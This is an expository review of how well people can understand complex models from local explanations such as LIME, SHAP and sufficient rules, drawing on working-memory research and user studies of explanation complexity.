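# Human memory and comprehension as a limit on understanding complex models through local explanations

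## Local and global explanations

Banks, hospitals and websites use statistical models, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, that are too complex for a person to trace from input to output. The field of explainable AI develops methods for describing such models in terms people can use. Many of its best-known methods explain one output at a time, so someone who wants to know how the whole model behaves has to work it out from individual cases. How well people can do this depends on what they can remember, attend to and infer.

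A *local explanation* explains why a model gave its output for one input, and may also hold for similar inputs. A *global explanation* describes how a model behaves over all the inputs it is meant for. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) illustrates the difference with an astronomer who wants to know which features govern galaxy formation in general and a loan applicant who wants to know why their application was rejected.

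Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, define a global explanation as one that lets a person follow the entire reasoning leading to every possible outcome. No one can do that with a large neural network, so researchers often show people a *surrogate model*, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one. A small decision tree fitted to a neural network's outputs is a typical example.

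The surrogate is only worth reading if it is *faithful*, meaning it closely matches what the model does. Guidotti and colleagues call this fidelity and compute it like accuracy, but with the model's outputs in place of the true answers. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 92 of 100 applicants scores 92%, whether or not the model was right about them. Agreement on outputs is a fairly weak standard, since two models can give the same answers for different reasons. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a stricter one, defining faithfulness as consistency with the model's decision process.

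Local and global explanations turn out to be two settings of one definition. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, start with a model f, a simple candidate model T and a region A of the possible inputs. T explains f on A if it meets two conditions:

- its error on A is within a small tolerance of the lowest error that any candidate of its kind can reach;
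- its complexity (the number of rules, say, or the depth of a tree) stays below a fixed threshold.

An explanation is local if A is a small ball around one input, and global if A contains every input that matters for the task. A *regional explanation* falls between the two and covers a stated part of the inputs, such as all houses above a given size. The definition doesn't specify how wide the ball should be or how much complexity a reader can handle. Because the first condition is relative, a poor surrogate can meet it when every other simple model is worse.

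### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a small surrogate model around one input. One of the paper's examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". LIME represents a message as a list of words, each present or absent. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random, runs the classifier on each copy, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, allowing at most K words to have nonzero weights. Those words and their weights are the explanation.

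In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the model and x is the input. Each z is an altered copy of x, and z′ is the same copy written as a list of present and absent words. The proximity weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as copies get further from x. L is the surrogate's squared error, with copies near x counting most. Ω is the complexity term, which is infinite if g uses more than K words and zero otherwise. An exact solution is impractical, so Ribeiro and colleagues first pick K words with Lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares.

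A single local explanation can reveal a problem in a model with high test accuracy. The newsgroup classifier was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing, but LIME's explanation of one message showed that the output depended on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

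The method's inventors described two limits. If the model's behaviour is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. The features used in the explanation can also be unable to express what the model relies on. For example, the presence or absence of image patches cannot adequately explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

They also stated that local faithfulness does not imply global faithfulness, which is the limit that matters most here. A feature that is important around one input may be unimportant over the whole range, and vice versa. They added that global faithfulness would imply local faithfulness. This is true of a perfect surrogate, but a surrogate that agrees with the model on 95% of inputs can still be wrong about every input in one small neighbourhood.

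### SHAP

LIME produces a *feature attribution*, a local explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. So does SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The numbers in a SHAP explanation have to add up:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

The first term, φ₀, is the model's average output. Each other term is the contribution of one of the m features, so the contributions sum exactly to the difference between the model's output at x and the average. The equation constrains the explanation only at x.

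SHAP calculates the contributions as if the applicant's features were revealed one at a time. Before any are known, the best guess at the output is the average. Each new feature changes the guess, and SHAP credits the feature with that change. When features interact, the size of the change depends on the order in which they are revealed, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one set of contributions adds up, together with the average, to the model's output and also meets two further conditions. A missing feature must contribute nothing, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. LIME's usual weights break at least one of these three requirements, but Lundberg and Lee derived different weights for the same kind of regression that satisfy them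 all.

Despite the uniqueness, someone still has to decide what "not knowing" a feature means. They can fill the gap with values drawn from other people in the data, or average only over people who share the features already known. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that these two approaches agree in general only when the features are independent. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two people who study the same model through different methods may therefore start from quite different explanations.

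### A loan model with two halves

Even correct local explanations can leave a reader badly informed about the model. Suppose a bank's model adds 20 points to the scores of self-employed applicants in cities and subtracts 20 from those of self-employed applicants in the countryside. Half of all applicants live in cities and half in the countryside, and self-employment is equally common in both. Employees get the same score wherever they live, and the model uses no other information.

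A self-employed applicant in the city asks how self-employment affected her credit score. It raised her score by 20 points, meaning that she would have scored 20 points lower as an employee if everything else had stayed the same. A self-employed applicant in the countryside asks the same question and learns that self-employment lowered his score. Both answers are correct, but neither shows how self-employment affects scores in the other place. Someone who read only the first answer could reasonably conclude that the bank favours the self-employed.

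SHAP assigns part of the difference to each of the two features that jointly produce it, so its values for this model are not plus and minus 20. If one applicant in five is self-employed, the contributions are as follows.

| Applicant | Score compared with the average | Contribution of employment status | Contribution of place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, city | +20 | +8 | +12 |
| Self-employed, countryside | −20 | −8 | −12 |
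| Employee, city | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Employee, countryside | 0 | +2 | −2 |

Every row adds up, as it must. The first row shows that place matters, but a reader who concludes that living in the city always adds 12 points will expect city employees to benefit too, and they score exactly the average. To see the interaction, a reader has to compare rows, holding several explanations in mind and noticing that the sign for self-employment changes with the place.

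### Testing whether people understand

People are poor judges of whether they have understood a model, so researchers usually measure understanding with a *simulation test*, in which a person predicts the model's output for a new input. The prediction should match the model's output even when that output is wrong.

Doshi-Velez and Kim described two simulation tasks. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and says what change would produce a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed counterfactual simulation so that the experimenter edits the input and the person predicts the new output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this later definition.

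Simulation tests are easy to design badly. A LIME explanation typically comes with the predicted probability, so people tested on the explained input can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore used different inputs in the forward test and edited inputs in the counterfactual test. They compared the results with a baseline in which people saw the same examples without explanations. They also required a prediction for every input and balanced the cases in which the model was right and wrong, so that knowing the correct label didn't help people predict the model's output.

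In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted again. The experiment tested five explanation methods on two kinds of data, with 32 students who had some training in computer science or statistics. With both versions of the test pooled, LIME raised accuracy on a table of personal data by about 11 percentage points (plus or minus 9), from an average of 71% before explanations. On film reviews it added 1 point to an average of 63%, well within the margin of error. No other method had a clear effect. One clear result among ten comparisons, from a small group of students, is modest evidence that local explanations transfer to new inputs. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them in the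 counterfactual test.

Because human participants are expensive, some researchers now have language models take the test instead. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that these language models can do well while barely using the explanations. With only a description of the task and the names of the classes, they matched the outputs of the model being explained more than 70% of the time on several datasets where always giving the true answer would have scored 50%. Adding explanations changed their predictions little. When the researchers hid the class names, the explanation that scored best simply revealed those names. High scores from language models on this test are weak evidence about what a human reader would learn.

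### Who needs the general picture

A rejected applicant usually needs only one explanation, because she wants to know why the bank turned her down and perhaps what she could change. If she suspects unfair treatment, she also needs to know how the model treats people unlike her. The explanation given to the self-employed applicant in the countryside shows that self-employment lowered her score by 20 points, but not that it raises the scores of city applicants by 20.

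An auditor looking for bias has to establish a pattern across groups, which an explanation of one applicant's result cannot do. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. The program had no information about ethnicity, yet it lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities based on surnames and places of birth. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that global understanding matters when the goal is science or detecting bias, and local understanding when someone has to justify a specific decision.

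Developers need to understand how a model behaves in general before they release it. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. They proposed a selection of explained examples for the second kind of trust. People who act on many predictions, such as loan officers and doctors, need a local explanation for each decision, often a quick one. Over months, they also form an idea of when to rely on the model and when to overrule it, which is a judgment about the model as a whole.

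In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that interpretability must take the user's limitations into account, and that no one can be expected to understand a prediction based on hundreds or thousands of features, even if they can see every weight. Interpretability also depends on the audience, since a machine-learning practitioner may be able to read a small Bayesian network, while a layperson may be more comfortable with a short list of weighted features. LIME allows for human limits by capping the number of features in an explanation at K. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that K could be as large as the user can handle, but they did not measure how large that is. They set K to 10 in their simulations and to 6 when they asked people to choose between two classifiers.

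## How much explanation a person can hold in mind

Designers who need a limit like LIME's K sometimes take it from research on short-term memory. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes an early program for learning chess endgames that limited each definition to seven clauses, plus or minus two, because psychologists had estimated that short-term memory holds about that many items. *Fairer Software Made Easier (using "Keys")* (Menzies, Peng and Lustosa, 2021) argues that people best understand models made of many small rules because memory holds only four to seven items.

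The numbers come from experiments in which people recalled lists of digits or words. Reading an explanation is a different task, so the limit may not apply to it.

### Memory span and chunks

*Working memory* is the small store where a person keeps and manipulates information for the task at hand. George Miller's article *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) discussed a simple test of it, in which an experimenter reads a list of unrelated items once and the listener repeats them in order. The longest list the listener can usually repeat is their memory span, which is about seven items for most adults.

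Miller noticed that the span changes fairly little with the kind of item, even though a word carries far more information than a binary digit. He concluded that the limit applies to *chunks*, groups of items that a person handles as one unit. The size of a chunk depends on what the person already knows. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of CIAFBINSA, which is nine letters to someone who sees no pattern but three chunks to someone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA.

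People can also stretch their span by repeating items under their breath or grouping them as they listen. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that made both difficult. In some, participants said an irrelevant word over and over while they memorised a list. In others, the list stopped without warning and they had to recall the last few items. In a third kind, they glimpsed a set of coloured squares and then judged whether a second set was the same. Under these conditions adults typically retained three to five chunks. The usability specialist Nielsen, in *Cognitive Load Is a Budget, Not an Enemy*, therefore calls Miller's figure optimistic and advises designers to plan for four. However, some neuroscientists cited by Menzies and colleagues argue that counting items is not the best way to measure this capacity.

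In all these tests, participants answered after the items had been taken away, but a rejected loan applicant who forgets the third reason on her letter can reread it.

### Relating several variables at once

Looking back helps less when a person has to combine several pieces of information in one step. Graeme Halford and colleagues studied this in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), using bar charts of statistical interactions. In an interaction, the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, as the effect of self-employment depended on place in the bank's model. If that pattern held for applicants under 40 but reversed for older ones, three variables would interact, and a reader would have to compare the contrast between city and countryside across the two age groups.

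Halford and colleagues found that participants interpreted the charts less accurately and more slowly with four interacting variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. They concluded that four interacting variables are about the most a person can process. The charts displayed the figures, so forgetting them can't fully explain the decline. Some of the difficulty may have come from searching a bigger chart, though, since each extra variable with two values doubles the number of combinations, from 8 with three variables to 32 with five.

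*Relational complexity* is the number of variables that a person has to relate in a single step. People often reduce it by working in stages or by treating several variables as one. For example, speed combines distance and time, and most people can compare two speeds without thinking about distance or time. But to say what happens to the speed when the same journey takes twice as long, they have to consider distance and time separately. Similarly, if a bank explains a loan decision using the ratio of repayments to income, the applicant has one variable to consider instead of two, but she has to consider both to work out the effect of a pay rise.

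The form of a rule also affects how hard it is to learn. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000), Jacob Feldman had people study objects sorted into members and non-members of a category, then tested how well they could sort the objects themselves. A logical rule defined each category. The rule's *Boolean complexity* is the length of the shortest formula that picks out the same objects, measured by counting every mention of a feature.

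Feldman tested 41 logically distinct types of category and found that the difficulty of learning a category rose in proportion to the length of the shortest formula that describes it. Suppose a bank approves the self-employed everywhere and rejects all employees. One term, "self-employed", describes the approvals. If the bank instead approves the self-employed in the city and employees in the countryside, the shortest description is "(self-employed and city) or (employee and countryside)", which has four terms. Both policies use no more than two features and approve two of the four kinds of applicant, but the second is harder to learn.

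Feldman's participants had to discover the rule from examples, whereas a written explanation can state it. Working out a model's general behaviour from many local explanations is more like the participants' task.

### Longer rules, new concepts and repeated terms

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured how the form of an explanation affects readers who can see it throughout. They wrote explanations as decision sets (collections of if-then rules) and asked participants whether a recommendation was consistent with the rules. The recommendations were meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about food or medicine. In one question, an alien is coughing at the weekend. The explanation defines "windy" as "coughing or checking the news" and includes a rule that the alien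 wants fruit and grains in windy weather at the weekend. The participant has to infer "windy" from the coughing, then use "windy" and the weekend to find the meal.

The researchers varied the length of the explanation (2, 6 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output), the number of new concepts (1 to 5), and how often the relevant conditions appeared (1 to 5 times). They also compared defining a concept under a name, such as "windy", with writing out its meaning wherever a rule needed it. They recruited 600 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and analysed responses from the 452 who passed the practice questions and finished each question within ten minutes.

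Lage and colleagues, from the same group, repeated the experiments with 900 recruits and kept 367 of them. They added simulation questions, in which participants chose a recommendation themselves, and counterfactual questions, in which they judged whether changing one observation would alter whether the recommendation was right. The table gives the estimated change, in seconds, in the time people took to answer correctly.

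| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues, meals | Same study, medicines | Lage and colleagues, meals | Same study, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each output | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concept written out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

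New concepts added the most time, and that effect was clear in all four columns. In the later study, the effect of extra lines was statistically significant for only one of the two topics, and repetition had no clear effect on time for either topic.

The effects on accuracy were much weaker. In the earlier study, longer explanations lowered accuracy and additional concepts raised it, but each effect was clear only for medicines. In the later study, no change to the explanation had a significant effect on accuracy, even though the longest explanation had ten lines. Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder explanations probably slowed them down instead of causing more errors. The later study also excluded more than half its recruits. Many were apparently rushing for the payment, but some may have found the rules hard, and excluding those people would hide part of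 the effect.

Names slowed people down by 8 to 15 seconds, although the researchers had expected them to help by shortening the rules that used them. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions made the explanation harder to scan. Another likely reason is that a new name isn't yet a chunk in Miller's sense. An intelligence analyst has known the letters FBI for years, but a participant had only just learned the definition of "windy" and might never use it again, because each question concerned a different alien. Neither study tested whether people would come to prefer the names with practice.

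Participants needed every new concept to reach the answer, but they could skip lines whose conditions didn't apply. In the later study, an extra concept added about six seconds and an extra line about one, which fits the idea that connecting pieces takes more effort than looking through more of them. People could still work through the concepts one at a time, which may be why even five caused no clear drop in accuracy, whereas Halford's participants were guessing when they faced five interacting variables.

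The type of question affected readers' performance at least as much as the explanation did. In the later study's experiments on length, counterfactual questions took about 14 seconds longer than simulation questions for meals and 21 seconds longer for medicines. The odds of answering them correctly were also lower, at roughly a fifth of the odds for simulation questions for meals and a quarter for medicines. For a counterfactual question, the reader has to work out what the same rules imply before and after a change, then compare the results. Part of the gap may come from scoring, because the researchers accepted any suitable combination of categories in the simulation questions.

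### Visible weights and missed mistakes

A person can check an output against a rule without judging whether the output is sensible. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) examined that judgment in four experiments with 3,800 participants on Mechanical Turk. The participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

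The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two features or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and practised on ten apartments with known prices. For each of twelve new apartments, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Ten of the twelve were ordinary apartments, and for these everyone with a model saw the same predictions.

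People who saw two visible weights were best at predicting the model's output, and people who saw eight were worst, behind even those who saw none. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, but the same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 750 new participants and apartment prices cut to a tenth. One plausible reason is that people who see eight weights may try to do a long sum in their heads, while those who see none can estimate from the prices of similar apartments.

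Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it better. People whose model had two visible weights followed its predictions no more closely than people whose model had eight hidden ones. Participants with a model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than those without one, but they would have done better by copying the model.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights had enough information to notice the problem, yet in both experiments they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't. The other apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the two groups did not clearly differ in how closely they followed the model's prediction for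 it. But people who could see the weights estimated its price less accurately than those who couldn't, and people with no model made the best estimates.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. This time, seeing its weights didn't make them worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that looking at the apartment first had helped people notice its odd layout. To test this, they ran a fourth experiment with 800 people and warned half of them that certain apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again kept people closer to the inflated predictions when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one.

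The researchers attribute the missed mistakes to information overload. If they mean that the information exceeded people's working memory, the explanation is doubtful, because every model in the fourth experiment had only two features. The weights for bathrooms and floor area may instead have drawn attention away from the number of bedrooms, which that model didn't use. The effect of the warning can't show which explanation is right, because a warning would help a distracted reader as much as an overloaded one.

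### Counting chunks in charts

Many explanations are charts, which don't have lines or clauses to count. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) tried to measure a chart's cognitive load by counting *visual chunks*. They worked with generalised additive models, which calculate a separate effect for each feature and add the effects together. The whole model can be described with one line graph per feature, showing how the effect on, say, a house price changes as the feature increases.

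Their count assumes that readers split a curve at each peak and trough, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. Straight-line graphs and bars count separately, because they may take more or less effort to read. The total load is proportional to

(chunks in curved graphs) + α · (straight-line graphs) + β · (bars)

where α and β are weights to estimate from data. To estimate them, the researchers gave each participant one of 27 sets of charts with 4, 8 or 12 features. Participants knew they would have to recall the charts from memory, and the researchers recorded how long they studied them. Of the 1,318 people who attempted the test, 305 passed a strict screening.

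Participants studied for longer when there were more graphs and bars. On a logarithmic scale of time, a bar added about two-thirds as much as a straight-line graph, and one chunk of a curve added a little over half as much. A typical curve had three or four chunks, so it took longer to study than a straight line. The number and type of charts, together with the participant's age and accuracy of recall, accounted for 34% of the variation in study time.

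These results support counting charts more strongly than counting chunks. Nearly all the curves had a similar number of turns, so the experiment could barely separate the effect of another curve from the effect of another turn. When the researchers included both in the calculation, extra turns went with slightly shorter study times. They then merged the two measures into one estimate per chunk. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) focus on the turns, which they call kinks, and examine how such visual properties relate to the load that readers perceive. Perceived load differs from study time, and it doesn't establish how much a reader has understood.

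Abdul and colleagues use their count to simplify charts with COGAM, which smooths curves, replaces nearly straight ones with bars and drops features that contribute little. After simulations on four datasets and a comparison with 398 users, they concluded that COGAM can reduce the load without making the explanation less accurate, or make it more accurate without adding load. How much it can simplify a chart depends on the data, because a bar can't show a price that rises at some house ages and falls at others.

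### When a learned rule helps or harms

Sometimes the reader has to apply an explanation after it has disappeared. Ai and colleagues studied such a case by teaching people game strategies that a program had learned. They define the explanatory effect as

(accuracy after studying the explanation) − (accuracy after learning without it)

and call an explanation harmful when the result is negative. They propose that a rule helps only if it falls within a *cognitive window*, which has two conditions. The rule has to be simple enough to learn, and applying it has to take less mental work than solving the problem without it.

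For the first condition, Ai and colleagues model a learner as someone searching among all the possible rules of a given form. If there are m templates for a clause, p basic concepts and at most j conditions in a clause, the number of possible rules with n clauses is

mⁿ · p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

In their game, m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2, so each additional clause multiplies the number of possibilities by 32. Four clauses allow about a million possibilities, and seven allow about 34 billion. For the second condition, they count the symbols that someone would process while applying the rule. A board with nine squares counts as ten symbols, one for each square and one for the board.

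The experiment used the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The game has nine territories, each of which lies on an island and contains one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Ninety people took part through Mechanical Turk, and the main analysis covered the 58 with average initial scores. Of these, 29 studied explanations in words and pictures, and the other 29 learned without them. Both groups answered 15 questions, practised on nine positions with the correct moves revealed, and then answered 15 rotated versions of the original questions.

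The effect depended on how many moves were needed to win:

- One move: the explanation made no clear difference. Telling someone to take the winning territory saves them no work.
- Two moves: people with the explanation did better (p = 0.028). The rule told them to create two threats at once while leaving the opponent none, so they didn't have to consider every reply.
- Three moves: scores fell among people who studied the explanation (p = 0.005). The full rule had seven clauses, and the researchers think people learned only parts of it.

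This is the most direct evidence that an overly long explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation, although it comes from one small experiment. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, perhaps because many players already knew the game. A trial of the Island Game with university students had only nine people in the analysis of scores, seven with explanations and two without.

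The exact limit on rule length is less certain than the harm from exceeding it. Ai and colleagues put the limit at two clauses for the Mechanical Turk group and four for the students, based on how much of the strategy participants could describe in writing. Many of those descriptions came from the same experiment in which scores dropped on the seven-clause rule, so the drop isn't an independent test of either number. To find out where a rule becomes too long, researchers would have to set a limit in advance and then test new rules above and below it.

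### From seven items to a maximum length

An explanation on a page serves as external memory. A reader can check an applicant against the third line of a ten-line rule without remembering the first two. This helps explain why ten lines had no clear effect on accuracy in the experiments by Lage and colleagues. Memory span matters more when the explanation is out of sight, as it was for players of the Island Game and as it is for a loan officer who reads an explanation in the morning and judges a similar case in the afternoon.

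A fixed number of items also doesn't account for what the reader already knows. Menzies and colleagues draw on research by Larkin and colleagues (1980) into how experts and novices solve physics problems. Experts recognise patterns stored in long-term memory that tell them what to do, while novices fill their short-term memory with steps still to be taken. A doctor may likewise read five symptoms as one familiar illness, while a patient sees five separate facts. If K is set to seven features, the doctor may easily hold the explanation in mind when it is already too much for the patient.

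A limit on working memory does not cap what someone can learn over time. People learn thousands of words a few at a time, and they can learn rules in the same way. An early version of the apartment experiment happened to provide some evidence of this. Participants who had seen a model with two visible weights began to estimate new prices closer to the model's predictions than other participants did, even before seeing those predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think these participants had learned the weights, which were $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Learning two constant numbers is much easier than retaining many different explanations, so how well people can do the latter is a separate question.

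Short explanations also leave out information the reader may need. If a model uses 30 features and the explanation names six, the reader can't know when one of the other 24 will change the output. Lage and colleagues cite a study of a recommendation system by Kulesza and colleagues (2013), which found that more complete explanations were important for building an accurate *mental model*, a person's own idea of how the system works. They also cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret than smaller ones. A limit on length therefore has to balance the effort of reading against the information left out.

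The remaining limit is on relating several pieces at once. Kushwaha, Srinivasa Ragavan and Roy (2025), in *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability*, argue that the load a piece of information places on memory depends on how its elements are connected as well as how many there are, because a reader has to hold closely related elements in working memory together. *A Cognitive Load Theory (CLT) Analysis of Machine Learning* (2024) similarly proposes using research on mental load to design better explanations, and its examples include LIME and SHAP. Neither paper tests its claims, but the first paper's argument is consistent with Halford's results.

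By that reasoning, ten features that simply add up may be easier to understand than four that interact. The reader can take the ten one at a time and keep a running total, but has to consider the four together because the effect of each depends on the others. This is an inference from statistical charts to explanations of models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the number of features in a model without interactions, and the decision sets let readers work through the concepts one by one. A direct test would vary how many pieces of an explanation interact while keeping its length the same.

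A designer can spare readers some of this work by stating the interaction explicitly. The sentence "Self-employment raises the score in the city and lowers it in the countryside" covers both halves of the bank's model, and each applicant needs only one of them. This approach becomes unwieldy as more features interact. If the effect of self-employment depended on four other features with two values each, a complete account could need 16 statements. Each would be easy to read, but a reader would still have to connect them to understand the whole model.

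## How many local explanations a complex model needs

The 16 statements about self-employment would become 32 if its effect depended on a fifth two-valued feature. Some other models with as many features need only one statement. The number of statements depends on how the model combines its features and on the form of the explanation.

### Weights and rules

Suppose a bank scores applicants by adding 3 points for every year in their current job and subtracting 2 for every late payment. An explanation that lists these two weights is correct for every applicant, so one is enough. SHAP values differ from person to person, but a reader who knows the averages can work out the weights from them. If the two features are independent and the average applicant has been in their job for three years, someone with five years gets a contribution of 3 × (5 − 3) = +6, and dividing that by the two-year difference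 gives the weight of 3.

One local explanation is enough for a linear model only because the reader already knows that the model is linear. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied what a reader can learn from an explanation when they know much less about the model. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could still be the true one. Without further conditions, SHAP explanations are not informative about a model that could be any decision tree. Neither are *anchors*, which are rules that state a few conditions under which the output nearly always stays the same. Intuitively, a big enough tree can match the explanation near one applicant and do anything elsewhere.

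The number of explanations needed also depends on whether they are rules or weights. A *sufficient rule* fixes the values of some features and guarantees the output whatever the others are. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) explains decisions with minimal sufficient rules, which lose their guarantee if any condition is removed. Suppose the bank checks 11 yes/no conditions and approves everyone who meets at least six. Eleven equal weights and a threshold describe this model completely. But each minimal rule for approval names six conditions, and there are 462 ways to choose six from 11, so approvals need 462 rules. Rejections need another 462. All of these rules are needed, because an applicant who meets or fails exactly six conditions falls under only one of them.

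An applicant who meets all 11 conditions falls under all 462 approval rules, so even a single decision can have more explanations than anyone would read. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* gives a smaller example, in which an applicant called Robin gains admission for five separate sufficient reasons. Three of them include a protected feature (one that ought not to affect the decision) and two don't, so someone who read only one reason could get the impression that the decision relied on a protected feature or that it didn't. The number of reasons for one decision can grow exponentially with the number of features, and *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) notes that this can happen even in a decision tree, which people often choose because it is easy to read. Finding one reason in a tree is computationally easy, but listing them all may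 not be feasible.

### The odd-number model

Suppose a model takes k yes/no features and outputs "yes" if an odd number of them are on. Changing any one feature changes the output, so a rule that leaves even one feature open doesn't determine the output. Every sufficient rule therefore has to fix all k features and applies to exactly one input. Covering all 2ᵏ inputs takes 2ᵏ rules, which is 1,024 for 10 features and more than a million for 20, even though one sentence can describe the whole model.

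*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) includes a similar model with two features, which outputs "yes" when both features are on or both are off. This model has two minimal rules for "yes", and each specifies the values of both features. The bank that approves self-employed people in the city and employees in the countryside follows the same pattern.

Feature attributions are far fewer in this case, but they don't help anyone predict the output for a new input either. Suppose there are 10 independent features, each on half the time. Someone who knows nine of them still has a fifty-fifty chance of guessing the output. SHAP therefore credits the whole change to whichever feature is revealed last, and averaging over all orders splits the credit equally among the features. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, every feature gets +0.05 when the output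 is "yes" and −0.05 when it is "no". All 1,024 inputs share these two explanations.

A reader who studies a few dozen rules might notice the pattern and correctly guess the rest. But each rule covers a single input, so even someone who had read 1,023 of them would have no guarantee about the last. Feldman's experiments on learning categories suggest that most people wouldn't find the pattern anyway, because the model, though simple to state, needs a long formula if the formula can use only "and", "or" and "not".

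Every input to the odd-number model has a sufficient rule. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that this holds whenever all inputs have the same size, because the whole input can then serve as its own explanation. For the odd-number model, the whole input is the only explanation.

When inputs vary in size, as texts and molecules do, even a whole input may not guarantee the same output for larger inputs that contain it. A review that says only "great" is positive, but "not great" contains the same word and is negative. Weinbauer and colleagues examined ten datasets of texts, proteins and molecules, and in nine of them at least one example was contained in another with a different label. A model that reproduces the labels in any of those nine can't have a sufficient rule for every input, however many rules the reader studies.

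A few conflicting examples can require relabelling much of a dataset. In a dataset of enzymes, only 2.2% of the examples were contained in another example with a different label, but removing every conflict would have required relabelling 82% of the data.

### Counts from trained models

Unlike the odd-number model, most real models allow rules that cover more than one input. How many rules they need depends partly on how many exceptions the reader will accept. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, show this with a model that predicts from US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared two anchors for a 38-year-old man who worked in farming or fishing. The looser rule applied to 7,438 people in the test data, and 95% of them got the same prediction as he did. The stricter rule added conditions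 and applied to 1,690 people, of whom 98% got the same prediction. Reducing the exceptions from 5% to 2% cut the rule's *reach*, the share of inputs to which an explanation applies, by more than three-quarters. A reader who insists on few exceptions will therefore need more rules to cover the same population.

A decision tree has exactly one local explanation per leaf, because the path from the top of the tree to a leaf explains every prediction made there. A tree with 2,048 leaves therefore has 2,048 local explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues trained trees of various sizes on the census data and tested how many people they had to sample to confirm that the same explanation always came with the same prediction. It always did, because the trees served as their own explanations. But their method gives no credit to an explanation that appears only once in the sample, since there is nothing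 to compare it with. A small sample was enough for an accurate estimate with 64 leaves, but with 2,048 leaves they needed 4,300 people before the estimate reached even 0.9, when the true value was 1.

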